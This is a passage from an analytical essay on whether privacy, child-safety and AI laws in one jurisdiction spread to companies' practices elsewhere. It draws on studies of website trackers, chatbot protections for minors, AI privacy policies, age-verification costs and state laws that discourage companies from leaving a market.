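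Large companies had to spend a lot on GDPR compliance whatever they did in other markets. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a survey by the consultancy PwC in which 68 percent of American companies expected to spend between $1 million and $10 million on the GDPR, and 9 percent expected to spend more. A company that has built tools for deleting Europeans' data can offer them to Americans for much less than the original cost, so *U* may be small.

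Studies of websites have found some spillover. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect until six months after. They found that sites connected visitors' browsers to outside companies, such as advertisers and analytics firms, substantially less often, including sites that the GDPR did not legally bind. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied about 27,000 leading websites and found that the number of outside technology companies they used for visitors from the EU fell by 15 percent just after the law took effect. By the end of 2018, the number had returned to its earlier level.

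The first study is better evidence of a Brussels effect, because it includes sites with no legal duty to change. But the owners of those sites may not have decided to follow European law. If an advertising company changed its software for every customer, a website in Kansas that used it would have changed too. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, over a political consultancy's use of Facebook data, also broke two months before the law took effect and may have made companies everywhere more careful.

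Frankenreiter (2022) was more skeptical in *Cost-Based California Effects*. Frankenreiter compared the privacy policies of several hundred American online services and found that many offered Europeans protections they did not offer Americans. The comparison produced no strong evidence that the cost of distinguishing the two groups led services to treat them alike. These findings are compatible with the studies of connections. A website can use fewer trackers for everyone and still give only Europeans the right to have their data deleted, because that right is easy to limit to one group.

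### Protections for minors and safety frameworks

Chatbot companies introduced several protections for minors in all states at once, often before a law required them. OpenAI launched parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company. California's SB 243 didn't become law until October. Later that month, Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with them. Even SB 243, the strictest state rule, doesn't require such a ban.

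Lawsuits and publicity explain these changes better than local AI laws do. Several states had begun investigating Character.AI after a 2024 lawsuit over another child's death, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). A family can sue over a child's death in any state, under ordinary laws on negligence and defective products. A company that fears such lawsuits gains little by protecting only children in California, so it has little reason to work out where a child lives. The result looks like the strictest state's rule applied everywhere, though no single state's chatbot rule produced it.

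Voluntary protections are easier to undo. Character.AI's parent company went bankrupt in 2026. That October, 40 attorneys general warned the bankruptcy court that Character.AI's restrictions on minors were incomplete, that nothing compelled the company to keep them, and that a buyer could reverse them.

State rules for children also keep changing. In October 2026 New York further restricted how companion chatbots may behave with children (Associated Press, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). A provider that wants one policy for the country will have to revise it after each such law, so it may prefer to influence laws before they pass. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies have tried to write state safety rules that exempt some of their main products.

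Companies that build the most advanced models have moved toward a single policy for a different reason, which is the cost of writing separate ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published frameworks for managing severe risks by May 2024, before California, New York or the EU required them. When California's SB 53 was about to take effect, Anthropic published a "Frontier Compliance Framework", which it described as covering that law and other regulatory requirements. It kept its older voluntary policy as a separate document. Anthropic wrote the new document because of the law, but writing one for each jurisdiction would have repeated much of the same work. A company has one model to test, and most of what it tells California about the tests is also true for New York and the EU.

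Reputation is the more likely reason companies adopted the earlier voluntary frameworks, since no law required them. The frameworks also made the later laws easier to comply with, because each company had already done much of the work.

### What AI companies write in their privacy policies

AI companies' privacy policies show both tendencies. In *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 related documents from 11 providers in five countries, up to August 2025. They compared each version with the one before and sorted 3,463 changes by subject. The section on what data the company collects usually changed the most, but the section on particular regions and audiences also changed often.

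Providers handle local privacy law in three ways. Some write a separate policy, as OpenAI does for Europe. Some add a section, as Anthropic does for Brazil. Others publish a supplement, such as Meta's terms for its AI services in the United Kingdom. Meta's US terms also tell users not to upload images of people who live in Illinois or Texas unless they are legally allowed to consent on those people's behalf. This costs Meta almost nothing and moves the problem of locating a face to the user, who may have no idea where everyone in a group photo lives. (Tao and colleagues connect the clause to a $1.4 billion settlement under Illinois law. As EFF explains, that settlement was with Texas, and the one in Illinois was for $650 million.)

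Some providers have replaced the names of particular laws with general wording. OpenAI renamed its "California privacy rights" section "Additional U.S. State Disclosures" and replaced mentions of California's privacy act with "local law". The French company Mistral put the GDPR and California's act under one heading, "Applicable Data Protection Law". Tao and colleagues think the companies want one text that covers many laws without constant rewriting.

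A company can standardize its policy without adopting one rule for all. If the policy promises to respect each user's rights under local law, a Californian and a Texan have different rights under the same wording, and the company may treat them differently. A study of policies can't show whether it does, because it compares what companies write and doesn't test their services.

Tao and colleagues also treat the links between regulatory action and providers' changes as correlations. OpenAI expanded its explanations about a month after Italy's order, and xAI added a section on Europe nearly three months after an Irish regulator went to court over the use of Europeans' posts to train Grok. But changes also often coincided with product launches, so a new paragraph about images may have more to do with a new image feature than with any regulator. The EU's AI Act had left very little trace by August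 2025, when most of its duties did not yet apply, and only Mistral mentioned it explicitly.

### Why small companies leave first

A small company earns less from each state than a large one does, but many of its compliance costs are almost as high. Engine, a group that lobbies for startups, estimated that even a small company would spend at least $500,000 on age verification, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bluesky's Mississippi Exit Highlights Cost of Age Verification* (2025). Mississippi has slightly less than 1 percent of the US population, so a social network whose revenue is spread evenly across the country would need almost $60 million a year in US revenue before Mississippi's share covered that cost. Engine has a reason to estimate high, but if the cost were only $100,000, the network would still need more than $11 million.

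Bluesky's decision to leave Mississippi makes sense given these numbers, and so does its partial return once it had to build age checks for Australia anyway. Nextdoor, a social network for neighborhoods, stopped people under 18 in Mississippi from creating accounts but kept serving adults. This probably cost it very little, since people mostly use Nextdoor to find local services and lost pets.

By the same arithmetic, small companies can't keep leaving states. Sam Castic, a privacy lawyer, told Bloomberg Government that pulling out of one smaller state might make sense, but wondered what would happen with "five or 10 or 15 states". If ten states the size of Mississippi accept the same age check, the company can spread the $500,000 over all of them and break even at about $6 million in US revenue. Different rules in each state would remove much of that saving.

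A small company that builds on someone else's model may not have this choice. If the provider applies one rule everywhere, the company gets that rule too.

Large customers can impose rules in the same way. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) considers African organizations that the Act may not clearly cover, but whose European customers or multinational parent companies still demand evidence about testing, data and security. A small firm in Nairobi with one important client in Frankfurt may have to meet European standards for that client, and may not be able to afford a second process for everyone else. By Bradford's theory, the firm would then have adopted the EU's rule, though more because of its client's purchasing requirements than because of any regulator.

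### Laws that make leaving harder

Texas has tried to stop some companies from leaving. Its HB 20, enacted in 2021, forbids social networks with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States from censoring people because of their viewpoint or their location in Texas. The law counts denying someone equal access as censorship, so a network that blocked all Texans to avoid the law would apparently break it. Under such a law, the provider in the cost comparison could not choose to give up *R*.

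The courts haven't decided whether a state can forbid companies to leave. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that Texas could not dictate how a platform arranges its main feed, but it sent the case back to the lower courts without ruling on the location clause. That clause could weaken Texas's defense against a Commerce Clause challenge. In the pork case, four Justices rejected the producers' claim partly because the producers were free to stop selling in California, and a state that forbids companies to leave can't use that argument. HB 20 covers sites where users post for one another, so it probably doesn't apply to an ordinary chatbot. The chatbot laws in California, New York and Nevada leave companies free to withdraw.

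Australia has proposed making withdrawal expensive instead of illegal. In 2023 Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada to avoid paying Canadian publishers under a new law. The following year, Australia's government proposed a charge that large platforms would owe whether or not they carried news, and could reduce by making deals with publishers. A platform that dropped news would lose its news business and still owe the charge. This would deter platforms only because they want to keep the rest of their Australian business, so a small AI company with no other business in the country could still leave.

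The US government has also discouraged companies from applying foreign rules to everyone. In August 2025 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to more than a dozen technology companies about European and British laws on online content. He warned that censoring Americans or weakening their privacy to comply with such laws could count as an unfair or deceptive practice, and was concerned that companies might do this to simplify compliance. The letter doesn't have the force of law, and a company that openly tells Americans which rules it follows would be hard to accuse of deception. But for a provider that takes the threat seriously, a separate European version is safer than applying a European speech rule everywhere.
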